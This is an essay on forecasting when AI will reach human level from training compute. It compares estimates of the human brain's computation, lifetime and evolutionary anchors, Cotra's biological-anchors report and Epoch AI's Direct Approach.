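Another reader asked whether the writer would side with Garfinkel if there were a better measure of progress toward human-level AI. In the reader's example, everyone knows that AI will reach human level once it can master a set of Atari video games from only 10,000 samples of play, and trusts that measure more than any comparison with the brain's compute. The writer doubted that such a measure could exist, since a system might pass the Atari test without being general, or be general and fail it. But the writer would side with Garfinkel if a good measure did exist and people had already known roughly where AI stood on it, and how fast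 it was improving, before OpenAI published its graph.

That concession shows where the two disagreed. A forecaster with a trusted measure of capability can extrapolate progress directly, and learning that compute has grown quickly then only means that each unit of compute has brought less progress and that the growth will end sooner. The reader admitted to having only impressions, which worked like a weak version of such a measure, but trusted them more than a forecast from compute alone. The reader concluded that people who forecast from impressions of progress and hadn't known how fast compute was growing should push their dates back. The writer put little trust in such impressions and preferred compute because it is easy to count, guessing that AGI would need between 18 and 300 years' worth of a brain's computation. But when asked what would happen after AI systems reached that range,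 the writer could offer only intuition about when the right algorithms would turn up, so measuring compute had only postponed the judgement about capability until step (c).

### A recount test

Forecasters can check how far a threshold meets Garfinkel's condition by asking whether the threshold, in FLOP, would change if past compute estimates were corrected. For example, an auditor might find that AlphaGo Zero and the other giant systems of 2017 used 1,000 times more compute than OpenAI had calculated, while the figures for 2012 were correct and every system's abilities were unchanged.

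The auditor's report doesn't change an independent estimate of the threshold, such as Carey's median figure, which depends on the number of neurons in a brain and the computing power needed to simulate each one. AlphaGo Zero is then about 3.5 times short of the threshold instead of 3,500 times.

With a dependent estimate, the threshold moves further away. In the worked example, one unit of progress has now taken 8.48 orders of magnitude of compute, so AGI needs another 25.4 orders instead of 16.4, and the starting point is also three orders higher. The Direct Approach, which derives a threshold from how language models improve with scale, produces a dependent estimate.

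Estimates that combine a figure from the brain with one from machine learning, as Cotra's do, fall in between. As a simple example, one of Carey's milestones is the compute needed to run a brain for nearly 300 years instead of 18. The 300 years is how long a person would take, at an hour a game, to play the roughly 2.5 million games AlphaGo Zero played before it became superhuman. This milestone would rise a thousandfold if the auditor's extra compute went into 1,000 times as many games, but it wouldn't change if the compute went into a larger network.

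An estimate can also lose its independence after someone has made it. Moravec's brain figure, the lowest that Carey used, comes to about 200 petaflop/s-days for an 18-year childhood, and AlphaGo Zero had already used nine times that. A forecaster might reasonably drop Moravec's figure because AlphaGo Zero could only play Go, although the inference is shaky, since DeepMind gave the system nothing else to learn. The choice of brain estimates would then depend on a judgement about what AI systems have achieved with a given amount of compute. After the recount, AlphaGo Zero's total would be nearly 1.9 million petaflop/s-days, and the same reasoning would remove every estimate below that.

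## Step one: estimating the compute of a human brain and a human childhood

A brain-rate estimate is the number of operations per second a computer would need to do what a working brain does. Multiplying it by the number of seconds in a childhood gives a total that forecasters can compare with the compute used in a training run. Brains don't do arithmetic the way computers do, so nobody can measure the rate directly, and every estimate depends on a choice about what counts as an operation in the brain. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS*, last updated in 2019, collects published estimates ranging from 10^12 to 10^28 FLOP/s.

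*How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith 2020), an Open Philanthropy study, compares the main ways to estimate how many FLOP/s would be enough for any cognitive task a human brain can do, given the right software. Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts for the study. He was estimating B in the model above, which may be far more than the true minimum M.

### Counting spikes

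Carlsmith gives most weight to the mechanistic method, which counts the events in the brain that a computer would have to reproduce. Neurons send each other brief electrical pulses, or spikes, across junctions called synapses. A spike that arrives at a synapse makes the receiving neuron a little more or less likely to fire. The method assumes that processes inside a cell affect behaviour only by changing the signals the cell sends out, so a model that reproduces those signals can ignore the rest of the biology.

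A brain has about 10^11 neurons and 10^14 to 10^15 synapses. Carlsmith estimates that the average neuron fires 0.1 to 1 times a second, so the synapses together receive 10^13 to 10^15 signals per second. In the simplest model, each signal adds the strength of its synapse to a running total in the receiving neuron, which takes one operation. Carlsmith allows up to 100 operations, partly because a synapse's effect builds up and fades over some milliseconds. The engineer Rahul Sarpeshkar allows 40 for that alone. Multiplying signals per second by operations per signal gives 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s.

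The computer must also calculate when each neuron fires. A very simple model of a neuron takes 5,000 to 13,000 FLOP/s, while the Hodgkin–Huxley model, a set of equations for the currents through a neuron's membrane, takes about 1.2 million. Carlsmith allows 100 to 1,000,000 FLOP/s per neuron, which is again 10^13 to 10^17 for the whole brain.

Older estimates of this kind differ mainly in how many synapses they assume and how often neurons fire. In 1999 the inventor Ray Kurzweil multiplied 10^14 connections by 200 operations per second and got 2 × 10^16, close to the 10^16 usually attributed to him. The 200 comes from the five milliseconds a synapse needs to reset, so it is a maximum rate, not an average. The brain doesn't have enough energy to sustain that rate. According to calculations by the neuroscientist Peter Lennie, which Carlsmith relies on, an average of only 1.8 spikes per second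 would use more energy than the whole brain normally consumes, and 13 would use more than the whole body does. At one spike per second, Kurzweil's calculation gives 10^14 operations per second.

The mechanistic range could still be too low. Carlsmith counts no computation for a synapse while no spike is arriving. If a computer had to update every synapse once a millisecond regardless, it would need at least 10^17 to 10^18 operations a second. Single neurons may also do more computation than these models include. One team trained a deep neural network to reproduce a detailed model of one cortical neuron, and a brain's worth of such networks could need about 10^21 FLOP/s. Learning is another large uncertainty, because the molecular processes that change a synapse's strength are intricate and poorly understood. Carlsmith thinks they plausibly fit within his range, partly because many of them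 are slow.

Other considerations suggest a lower figure. Neurons are noisy and partly redundant, so modelling every one may be unnecessary. Evolution had to build the brain from slow, unreliable cells with limited energy, and could never start from scratch. Carlsmith found these reasons stronger than those for a higher figure, though he notes that it is generally easier to show that an amount of compute is enough for a task than that it is necessary. He also suspects that the experts he interviewed leaned towards low figures.

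Neuroscientists can't yet settle the matter by experiment. In 2017 Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording tried the field's standard methods on a simulated 6502, a microprocessor from the 1970s. They could observe and alter every part of it, but the methods still didn't reveal how the chip processes information. The roundworm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, and biologists have had a map of their connections since 1986, but when Carlsmith wrote, nobody had simulated a worm that behaved like a real one in a wide range of situations. By 2025, models could reproduce specific behaviours of the worm, according to *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues).

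### Scaling up from the eye

The functional method starts with a part of the brain whose job a computer can already do, then scales up to the whole brain. Moravec started with the retina. He took its job to be detecting edges and motion, and thought a program needed about 10^9 calculations a second to do it. The brain is between 1,000 and a million times larger than the retina, depending on whether one compares mass, volume, neurons, synapses or energy use, so the method gives 10^12 to 10^15 calculations a second for the whole brain. Writers cite different figures for Moravec's own estimate. Yudkowsky gives 10^13, Carey uses 3 × 10^13, and Carlsmith reports 10^14 from Moravec's 1988 book. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), Moravec predicted that cheap machines would have the necessary hardware in the 2020s.

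The retina does more than Moravec assumed. It anticipates motion, adapts to different lighting and signals when an expected stimulus fails to appear. Researchers have since trained deep neural networks to predict the spikes that the retina sends to the brain, and Carlsmith very tentatively estimates that modeling a whole retina this way would take 10^13 to 10^14 FLOP/s. That is at least 10,000 times Moravec's figure, and scaling it up to the whole brain gives 10^16 to 10^20 FLOP/s. However, the networks may be wasteful, and nobody has shown that the retina's job requires that much computation.

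Kurzweil also applied the functional method to other parts of the brain in 2005. One example was a simulated patch of the cerebellum, a region involved in coordinating movement. The simulation contained 10,000 neurons and needed about 10^8 calculations per second, or 10,000 per neuron. At that rate, a brain of 10^11 neurons would need 10^15 calculations per second. Carlsmith reports that a similar comparison with programs that locate the source of a sound gave 10^14.

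Carlsmith based one estimate on the visual cortex, which processes signals from the eyes. EfficientNet-B2, an efficient image classifier of the time, needed 10^9 FLOP per image. People recognise about ten images a second, so matching that rate takes 10^10 FLOP/s. Carlsmith then guessed how much of the visual cortex does comparable work, and how much more compute the program would need to do it as well as people do. If the share is 10 percent of the visual cortex and the program needs ten times the compute, the estimate for the whole brain is 10^13 to 10^14 FLOP/s. If the share is 1 percent of the primary visual cortex alone and the program needs a thousand times the compute, the estimate is 3 × 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s. He describes these guesses as "very made-up" in his summary of the work, Open Philanthropy's *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes to Match the Human Brain*.

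Functional estimates also depend more on AI progress than estimates based on counting spikes do. If researchers halve the compute that an image classifier needs, the functional estimate for the brain halves too.

### Heat and wiring

The limit method starts from the physical limit described earlier. A 20-watt brain can erase at most about 7 × 10^21 bits per second. Ordinary computer operations also erase bits, so an ideal computer running on the brain's power could do at most about 7 × 10^21 FLOP/s if each operation erased one bit, about 10^21 if each erased eight, and about 10^19 if its multipliers worked like today's.

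This limit is an upper bound on the compute needed to match the brain only if the brain's operations resemble FLOP. A chemical reaction that uses almost none of the brain's energy may take many FLOP to reproduce, and in theory a machine can do very complicated computations while erasing hardly any bits. Even so, several of the experts Carlsmith consulted were confident that the compute needed is far below the limit, and he thinks it is unlikely to be above it.

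The communication method infers computation from how fast signals travel through the brain's network. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in TEPS* uses traversed edges per second (TEPS), a measure of how fast a computer can follow links between points in a large network. If each spike crossing a synapse counts as one link, a brain manages about 2 × 10^13 to 6 × 10^14 TEPS. Eight large supercomputers could do 500 to 600 FLOP for each link they followed, and a brain with the same ratio would perform about 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s.

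AI Impacts values this method as a relatively independent complement to the other estimates. But the number of links comes from a synapse count and a firing rate, as in the mechanistic method, so any error in those affects both. The method adds the ratio, which reflects how engineers balance a supercomputer and may not hold for brains. Paul Christiano, who advised Open Philanthropy, instead compared the brain to a single V100, a chip that cost about $10,000 in 2020. He judged that the brain moves information no better than the chip does, which would suggest that it also computes no faster, at 10^14 FLOP/s or less.

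After weighing all four methods, Carlsmith concluded that 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not to be enough to match the brain. He gave less than a 10 percent chance that matching it requires more than 10^21 FLOP/s.

### Simulating a brain or matching what it does

Most of the figures far above 10^17 are for a different quantity, the compute needed to reproduce the brain's physical workings. In 2008 Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom estimated this for several levels of detail. A network of spiking neurons would need 10^18 FLOP/s, a detailed model of each neuron's electrical behaviour 10^22, and a model that also tracked the chemicals in the cells (the metabolome) 10^25. Simulating the random behaviour of single molecules would need 10^43. In an informal poll at a workshop on copying brains into computers, most people thought the necessary level of detail would take between 10^18 and 10^25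 FLOP/s.

A machine that only has to match what the brain accomplishes may need none of this detail, which was the point of Byrnes's comparison with the pocket calculator. The cost of a simulation depends on how awkward the physics is for a computer. A reader of the AI Impacts collection pointed out that simulating a few thousand molecules takes a powerful computer, although the molecules compute nothing of interest. (The terms are a trap here. Zanichelli and colleagues call a model that only matches outputs a "simulation" and one that reproduces the inner workings an "emulation", but many people who write about compute use "simulation" for both.)

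This matters for Carey, whose figures come from the AI Impacts collection. He took its median, 10^18, and said that it corresponded roughly to a brain simulated with Hodgkin–Huxley neurons, but his own inputs of 10^11 neurons and 1.2 million FLOP/s per neuron give 1.2 × 10^17, about an eighth of that figure. He also allowed that the brain might use only a fraction of the computation needed to simulate it, so the estimate could be too high by an order of magnitude or more. The 2019 reply to Garfinkel, *On AI and Compute*, goes further and sets the simulation figures aside because they vary mainly with the level of detail, which it considers irrelevant to how well a brain computes. It prefers the estimates of Moravec and Kurzweil.

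### What neuroscience has added since

The strongest recent evidence for a low estimate of the brain's compute comes from recordings of neurons in live animals. *Direct dependencies between neurons explain activity* (Lynn, 2025) tested whether real neurons behave like the units of an artificial network, which add up weighted inputs and turn the sum into a probability of firing. For each neuron, an algorithm picked the other recorded neurons whose activity best predicted its own, and the model left out any special effects of combinations of inputs. In the mouse hippocampus, which is important for memory and navigation, 15 inputs explained half the variability of a typical neuron and 214 explained more than 90 percent. The model explained 91 percent in the mouse visual cortex with 108 inputs, but only 62 percent in *C. elegans*.

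If 214 additions per neuron were enough for each 0.03-second step of the hippocampus recording, 10^11 neurons would need about 7 × 10^14 FLOP/s, close to Carlsmith's central figure. This estimate is only suggestive, because the inputs in Lynn's model are neurons active at the same moment, and two such neurons may be responding to a third instead of one driving the other. The activity that the model doesn't explain could also be important. Carlsmith had warned about this kind of test by comparing it to predicting speech. A person could predict a good deal about a conversation from typical volumes and turn-taking without being able to say anything meaningful.

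Predicting when a neuron fires also leaves out how the neuron learns. *Dendritic structure enables powerful plasticity* (Wilmes, Pfister and colleagues, 2026) argues that the branches through which a neuron receives signals form separate compartments, so one neuron can carry several pieces of information at once. Each synapse then has a specific error signal nearby to learn from, and a network can learn far more complex tasks than it could with simpler learning rules. If brains work this way, Carlsmith's estimate of the compute needed for learning may be too low, though by how much is unclear.

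Engineers may also be able to trade the complexity of each neuron for a larger number of neurons. *Scaling Laws and Tradeoffs in Recurrent Networks of Expressive Neurons* (2026) describes artificial networks whose neurons can be adjusted from very simple to more complex than those in the cortex. When the total number of parameters is fixed, a designer has to balance the number of neurons against their complexity. A machine might therefore do what the brain does with a different balance, and the compute needed to copy each biological neuron faithfully would then be a poor guide to the compute the machine needs.

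Recent estimates mostly reuse old assumptions. *High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain* (2025) gives 8.6 × 10^16 to 1.7 × 10^18 FLOP/s, but it assumes every neuron fires 1,000 to 2,000 times a second, the fastest its recovery time permits. With Carlsmith's firing rates, the same calculation gives 9 × 10^12 to 9 × 10^14 FLOP/s. Papers that need a figure for other purposes tend to choose one close to earlier estimates. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) uses Carlsmith's 10^15 FLOP/s. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of automation, raises that figure about thirtyfold to account for the brain's efficiency. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) uses 10^16 FLOP/s but concedes that the question "has no canonical answer".

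The range has hardly moved since 2020. Zanichelli and colleagues still describe which biological details a model needs as a "central, unresolved question". They also report that the main hardware bottlenecks in simulating a mammal's brain are now memory and the connections between chips, rather than the speed of arithmetic. Carlsmith had assumed that a machine would have enough of both. He mentions that Eugene Izhikevich lacked the 10,000 terabytes needed to store the synapses of his simulated brain and had to regenerate its anatomy at every time step. Even with a perfect figure in FLOP/s, a developer therefore wouldn't know which real computer is good enough.

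### From a rate to a childhood

An estimate of the brain's compute per second covers only running an adult brain, and training a system takes far more compute than running it. ResNet-152, an image classifier that Carlsmith uses as an example, needs about 10^10 FLOP to classify one picture but took about 10^19 to train, a billion times as much. Lifetime estimates account for training by treating childhood as the brain's training run.

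Eighteen years is 5.7 × 10^8 seconds, so the total is about 1.7 × 10^22 FLOP at Moravec's rate as Carey gives it, 5.7 × 10^23 at Carlsmith's and 5.7 × 10^26 at Carey's median. The choice of eighteen years hardly matters, since counting to age 25 would add less than 40 percent. A machine that performs 10^19 FLOP/s could do eighteen years of computation at Carlsmith's rate in 16 hours, provided the experience it learns from could be supplied that fast.

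Carey was careful about what such a total would buy. He thought an AI should be able to learn to solve about as wide a range of problems as an eighteen-year-old can if it had

- an algorithm for learning diverse tasks that used compute and data about as efficiently as the brain does;
- similar knowledge built in from the start;
- similar data;
- enough computation to simulate a brain for eighteen years, in enough detail to capture its intellectual performance.

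Only the fourth condition concerns compute, so a developer who has passed 5.7 × 10^23 FLOP has met just one of the four. A machine that met them all would be so much like a growing brain that the conclusion would be hard to dispute. Extra compute can sometimes make up for not meeting the others. For example, an algorithm that needs 1,000 times as many operations to learn the same things from the same data would take 5.7 × 10^26 FLOP at Carlsmith's rate. Missing data is harder to replace. A child learns a great deal from acting on the world and seeing how people react, and a system without that experience or a good substitute won't get it from more chips.

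Carey's second milestone, the 285 years a person would need to play AlphaGo Zero's practice games, makes some allowance for slower learning. It raises every total about sixteenfold, to 9 × 10^24 FLOP at Carlsmith's rate. Carey thought this could be too low, because general intelligence ought to take more examples than one board game. He also thought it could be too high, because AlphaGo Zero began with no knowledge of how people play, and the original AlphaGo, which learned from human games, needed about a tenth as many. Carey's assumption of an hour per game is also arbitrary, and at ten minutes a game the 285 years would shrink to about 48.

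### Whether evolution's work counts

A newborn's brain comes with a layout, a set of drives and ways of learning, all of which took evolution a very long time to produce. A lifetime estimate includes this inheritance at no charge. Carey's largest milestone charges for all of it, with figures from Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*. They started from the number of neurons alive at one time, most of which belong to insects. About 10^19 insects with 10^5 neurons each, as many as a fruit fly has, make 10^24 neurons, and they added a factor of ten for all other animals. Running 10^25 neurons for a billion years at 1 to 10^10 FLOP/s each takes 3 × 10^41 to 3 × 10^51 FLOP. (Shulman and Bostrom give the speed of a computer that could finish in a year, and print 10^31 FLOP/s as the low end. Their inputs give 10^34.)

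Even the lowest of these totals is more than 10^17 times the compute of a childhood at Carlsmith's rate. Developers probably wouldn't need most of it. Much of natural selection acted on other traits, such as immune systems, and evolution favoured intelligence only when the benefits outweighed drawbacks such as the extra food a larger brain needs. It also kept producing mutations that had always been lethal. Shulman and Bostrom think that avoiding such waste could reduce the compute needed by 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude, and see no good way to tell which.

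The evolutionary total isn't a safe upper bound either. It leaves out the animals' bodies and surroundings, which could take a lot of compute to simulate if realism matters. There is also a selection effect, because any intelligent species will find that evolution produced intelligence on its own planet, however unlikely that was. If intelligence evolves on only one planet in a trillion, one simulation of Earth's history would almost certainly not produce it.

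The genome gives some reason to think the inheritance itself is small. Human DNA has about three billion base pairs, each one of four letters, so it can hold at most 6 × 10^9 bits, or 750 megabytes. If the brain has 10^14 synapses and each stores 4.7 bits, a minimum that Carlsmith takes from one study, the synapses hold nearly 80,000 times as much. The genome is therefore too small to list the strength of every synapse, but it can specify cell types and rules for growth and learning. The rest has to come from development and experience. A commenter on *On AI and Compute* made a similar point about blackbirds, questioning how much evolution's many trials could pass on through so few genes. The post's author was more optimistic about evolution.

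But a short message can be very hard to find. A 100-bit password fits into 13 bytes, and someone guessing blindly may need 10^30 tries. If the brain's learning rules are similarly hard to find, developers will need either great insight or a lot of searching, and a lifetime estimate doesn't include the compute for that search. Carey guessed that human designers would supply most of the algorithm using hardly any compute, in which case it is reasonable to leave evolution out. We can't tell from the size of the genome which of these possibilities is right.

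### How far apart the estimates are

| Estimate | What it rests on | Rate (FLOP/s) | 18 years (FLOP) | 285 years (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, as Carey gives it | Retina, scaled up | 3 × 10^13 | 1.7 × 10^22 | 2.7 × 10^23 |
| Carlsmith, central figure | Mostly spikes at synapses | 10^15 | 5.7 × 10^23 | 9 × 10^24 |
| Kurzweil | Synapses at top speed; brain regions, scaled up | 10^16 | 5.7 × 10^24 | 9 × 10^25 |
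| Carey, median | Mixed collection of estimates | 10^18 | 5.7 × 10^26 | 9 × 10^27 |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, metabolome | Simulated cell chemistry | 10^25 | 5.7 × 10^33 | 9 × 10^34 |
| Shulman and Bostrom, corrected | All neurons for a billion years | – | 3 × 10^41 to 3 × 10^51 in total | – |

The childhood totals differ by a factor of more than 10^11. Measurement error accounts for only part of this, and better synapse counts won't close the largest gaps, which come from disagreement about how much of the brain's biology a machine has to reproduce. This disagreement also makes the median of all the estimates a poor compromise, because the median would change if a few more people published simulations of brain chemistry, even if nobody had learned anything about what brains can do.

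A forecaster who cares only about matching the brain's abilities can ignore its chemistry. Carlsmith's mechanistic range of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s then gives between 5.7 × 10^21 and 5.7 × 10^25 FLOP for a childhood. That range is narrow enough to be informative, but its width is still a problem for step (a), since at the growth rate Epoch AI reports, the largest training runs take almost six years to grow by four orders of magnitude. Allowing for learning as slow as AlphaGo Zero's means that training runs reach each point in the range about 21 months later.

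The spread of estimates also makes it easy to protect the argument from failure. If a forecaster expected AGI soon after 10^22 FLOP and it didn't arrive, they can raise the threshold to 10^24 and later to 10^27, citing a published estimate each time.

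## Step one by another route: thresholds from machine-learning trends

A lifetime estimate covers the computation a brain performs while a person grows up, but does not specify which algorithm a developer would run. Forecasters can also start with an existing algorithm and estimate how far they would need to scale it up to match human abilities. In the model above, this estimates R, the compute required with known methods, not the true minimum M.

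### A brain-sized network and its training examples

The best-known attempt is Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), the report that Yudkowsky attacked. Cotra asked how much compute it would take, using 2020 methods, to train a "transformative" model, meaning a single model that would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. That isn't quite AGI as defined above, but she thought such a model would probably have to learn new skills about as efficiently as a person. Karnofsky, in *Forecasting transformative AI*, calls her report the forecast he finds most informative.

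Most of her estimates come from one formula:

training FLOP = F × H × number of training examples

F is the compute the model uses per subjective second, the time it needs to take in as much as a person does in one second (three or four words, for a model that reads). H is the effective horizon length, the number of subjective seconds of experience needed to tell whether a small change has made the model better or worse. H is very short for a model that predicts the next word, but might be months for one that runs a company.

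Cotra based F on Carlsmith's central estimate for the brain, 10^15 FLOP/s, and raised it to 10^16 because she expected the network designs of 2020 to be somewhat less efficient than the brain's. She estimated the number of parameters from existing networks, which typically perform 1 to 100 operations per parameter for each input. A network that kept pace with a person would process between one input every ten seconds and ten inputs a second. At those rates, 10^16 FLOP/s corresponds to between 10^13 and 10^17 parameters, and she centred her estimate on 3 × 10^14, slightly fewer than the brain has synapses.

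The number of examples depends on the number of parameters, P. In one case, Cotra uses 1,700 × P^0.8, which for 3 × 10^14 parameters comes to 6.5 × 10^14 examples, or about two per parameter. With a horizon of 32 seconds, the total is 10^16 × 32 × 6.5 × 10^14, or about 2 × 10^32 FLOP. She uses a probability distribution for each quantity instead of a single value, and reports a median of about 10^31 FLOP for horizons this short.

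She also applied the formula to a smaller problem, training a model to learn an unfamiliar video game as fast as a person does. She assumed a horizon of one hour and a network of 3 × 10^9 parameters, between a bee's brain and a mouse's in size, running at 10^11 FLOP per subjective second. This gives 2 × 10^25 FLOP, which would have cost about $200 million in 2020, so she found it unsurprising that nobody had done it. This is weak support for the formula, since any formula that gave a high enough estimate would also explain why nobody had done it.

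### Seconds or years of experience per example

Cotra called H her biggest source of uncertainty. She found every value from one second to several years plausible, and because the formula multiplies by H, the answer varies by the same factor.

Much useful work seems to need only short horizons. A model can learn to handle customer calls or complete lines of code from examples that last minutes at most, and Cotra guessed that such models could automate, or make much more efficient, over 5 percent of the economically valuable work that people do. Long horizons may be needed for other work because neural networks learn slowly. Cotra doubted that researchers would soon write a training procedure as efficient as human learning, so she expected them to use the existing procedure to search for a model with its own, better way of learning. Evolution was a similar search, in which each trial lasted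 a generation. If it takes months or years of experience to see which of two models learns better, each training example will be that long.

Developers may be able to avoid this. Adults reward children for brushing their teeth long before the benefits arrive, and human raters could likewise reward a model for actions they expect to turn out well. Long-term skills may also be simple enough to learn from a few examples. OpenAI's Dota 2 system beat strong players with a horizon of about two minutes, much shorter than a full game, largely because its fast combat made up for mediocre strategy.

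One of Cotra's calculations shows how much the average horizon depends on the mix of training examples. Suppose a fraction q of the examples have a one-second horizon, the same fraction of the remainder have a ten-second horizon, and so on up to 32 years. The average horizon is 15 minutes if q is 0.8 and 4.4 years, about 150,000 times longer, if q is 0.2. Nobody knows q, or whether the examples would follow this pattern.

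### The anchors and their weights

Cotra calls each way of deriving a total an "anchor". The medians below are hers, and the weights come from Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors*, a 2022 summary of her report.

| Anchor | Source of the total | Median (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | A brain's computation up to age 32, times 1,000 | 10^28 after adjustment | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | Formula, with 1 second to 17 minutes per example | 10^31 | 15% |
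| Genome | Formula, with 7.5 × 10^8 parameters and 1 to 32 years per example | 3 × 10^33 | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | Formula, with 17 minutes to 12 days per example | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | Formula, with 12 days to 32 years per example | 10^38 | 20% |
| Evolution | All animal brains since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |
| None of these | More than any anchor implies | – | 10% |

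The evolution anchor is based on 10^21 animals being alive at a time, each with the nervous system of a tiny worm performing 10^4 FLOP/s. Multiplying their combined rate by the 10^16 seconds since neurons appeared gives 10^41 FLOP, slightly below the lowest of Shulman and Bostrom's corrected totals.

The genome anchor assumes that a model needs only as many parameters as human DNA has bytes, because evolution searched through compact genomes rather than all possible brains. Cotra doubted that researchers could soon design such a network. It would perform millions of operations per parameter at each step, compared with 1 to 100 for ordinary networks, and researchers would have to understand much more about what they were building. She also noted that if the anchor were right, a model that learns video games would have cost less than $3 million, so somebody should have trained one by then.

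David Roodman, who reviewed a draft in 2020, objected mainly to mixing the anchors. In *Roodman's thoughts on biological anchors*, he thought the frameworks behind them contradict one another. The lifetime anchor does assume that artificial learners are within a few orders of magnitude of human efficiency, while the evolution anchor assumes that designers can hardly improve on natural selection. A weighted mixture is still a reasonable way to express doubt about which is right, but its median reflects Cotra's confidence in each anchor rather than a measurement.

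The mixing may matter less than it seems to. According to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 reassessment, the high and low anchors roughly cancel out, so keeping only the brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days barely changes the forecast. The reassessment attributes the report's late date for AGI, around 2050, mostly to an underestimate of how fast algorithms would improve. It also treats the seconds-long horizon as ruled out, because AI systems can already do most tasks that take people seconds. But Cotra's horizon is the length of experience behind each training example, and a task can take much longer than the examples that taught the skill. Her short-horizon estimate is also untested, since the largest training runs of 2025 used about 10^26 FLOP and her median is 10^31.

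### The dispute over the lifetime anchor

The lifetime anchor is the closest of the six to the estimates in the last section. Cotra multiplied 10^15 FLOP/s by the 10^9 seconds in 32 years and got 10^24 FLOP, which would have cost about $10 million. She then raised the figure a thousandfold, "somewhat arbitrarily" in her words, because existing models needed far more data than a person gets in a lifetime and babies start with useful expectations about faces, objects and language. She also cited a comparison in which human technologies typically took 1,000 to 100,000 times more energy to make than their natural counterparts.

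She thought even 10^27 FLOP was too low an estimate. AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft program, had used about 10^23 FLOP and cost around $1 million to train. If the anchor were right, there was a large chance that a company could already have trained a transformative model for between $30 million and $1 billion. Many companies could have afforded that, but none had done it. She therefore set the probability of any requirement below 10^23 FLOP to about zero and reduced it for values up to 10^27. This removed about 30 percent of the lifetime anchor's probability and raised its median to 10^28.

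The anchor also conflicted with her own formula, which requires 6.5 × 10^30 FLOP for a brain-sized network even with a horizon of one second, thousands of times the lifetime figure. The two estimates could agree only if a much smaller network were enough or if researchers found a way to train a large one on far fewer examples.

Byrnes replied in *Brain-inspired AGI and the “lifetime anchor”* (2021), four years before his claim about training on a gaming card. He asked the reader to suppose that human intelligence comes from a learning algorithm that is fundamentally different from deep neural networks, and that people could understand this algorithm but haven't discovered it yet. There would be no reason for it to need as many examples as neural networks do. It also wouldn't count as evidence against it that rich companies have failed to train such a model, because they can't run an algorithm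 that nobody knows. Byrnes didn't fully believe these assumptions, but he argued that if they hold, training could plausibly cost under $10 million.

Byrnes also thought that Cotra's factor of 1,000 counted the inefficiency of machines twice, because Carlsmith had already converted the activity of neurons into computer operations. He drew a comparison with energy. At 5 × 10^9 FLOP per joule, a computer doing 10^15 FLOP/s draws 200 kilowatts, 10,000 times what a brain uses. Nobody would multiply that by another 1,000 to account for wasted energy, and Byrnes saw no better reason to do so with FLOP. He expected a factor well below one because a program need not simulate neurons at all, as in his comparison with the pocket calculator.

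This objection is sound for the brain's own algorithm, but part of Cotra's factor allows for neural networks needing more data than a child to learn. A forecaster assuming 2020's methods still needs that allowance, because translating neurons into FLOP doesn't reduce the number of examples a network needs. The two estimates of R assume different states of knowledge, and the absence of such products from rich companies is evidence only about the methods of 2020.

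### From prediction errors to human-like text

Epoch AI's Direct Approach doesn't rely on comparisons with the brain. *Scaling transformative autoregressive models* (Barnett and Besiroglu, 2023) starts from how language models improve as they grow. These models predict text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Their average error per token, called the loss, is higher when they give a lower probability to the token that actually comes next.

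Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind had fitted a formula to this loss in 2022. For a network with N parameters trained on D tokens, it is

loss = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

The 1.69 is the unpredictability of the text itself, which no model can remove. The other two terms shrink as the network and its training data grow. Their sum, x, is the model's excess loss.

Barnett and Besiroglu gave x a more intuitive meaning by imagining a judge who reads a text and has to decide whether a person or the model wrote it. An ideal judge, who knows exactly how likely each of them is to produce any given token, gains x units of evidence per token on average. Starting from even odds, this judge needs about 1.76 / x tokens to become 90 percent confident. Human judges miss most of the evidence, so they need s times as many. The average length of text needed to expose the model, k, is therefore

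k = 1.76 × s / x

A forecaster picks a value of k long enough that a model which passes for human over that length could do human work, then solves for x. Training takes about 6 × N × D operations, and with the best split between parameters and data, the formula for the loss gives the compute C that reaches a given x:

C ≈ 6 × (814 / x)^6.5

For example, suppose the model has to pass for human over 20,000 tokens, or about 15,000 words, and the judge is 50 times slower than the ideal one. Then x is 1.76 × 50 / 20,000, or 0.0044, and C is about 10^35 FLOP. Chinchilla, which Hoffmann and colleagues trained with about 6 × 10^23 FLOP, has an excess loss of about 0.24, so the same judge would expose it after about 370 tokens.

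These inputs are near the middle of the ranges Epoch AI's staff guessed, which were about 3,100 to 142,000 tokens for k and 10 to 290 for s. The exponent of 6.5 makes the answer very sensitive to both, so doubling k multiplies the compute by 90. If the two guesses are independent, the middle 70 percent of the resulting distribution runs from about 10^28 to 10^42 FLOP. Barnett and Besiroglu criticised Cotra's distribution for spanning more than 20 orders of magnitude, but their own distribution is at least as wide.

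They argue that experiments could narrow it. Volunteers could read a text one word at a time and stop when they are 90 percent sure who wrote it, which would measure s. Researchers could also apply the method to chess or Go and compare the predicted compute with the compute programs used to master those games. Cotra's anchors offer few such tests, because they predict the compute needed for a transformative model but very little about weaker ones.

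### Imitation as a ceiling

The Direct Approach assumes that a model whose output nobody can distinguish from an expert's is at least as competent as the expert. Barnett and Besiroglu illustrate this with a chess program that a grandmaster needs 250 moves, on average, to distinguish from another grandmaster. Most games end sooner, so the program must play at about grandmaster level.

A model can match an expert's results without imitating the expert. For example, a program can play Go better than any person in a style that is plainly not human. Imitating an expert almost perfectly is therefore harder than matching the expert's results, so the method gives an upper bound on the compute required. A developer who trains a model to win rather than to imitate people may need much less.

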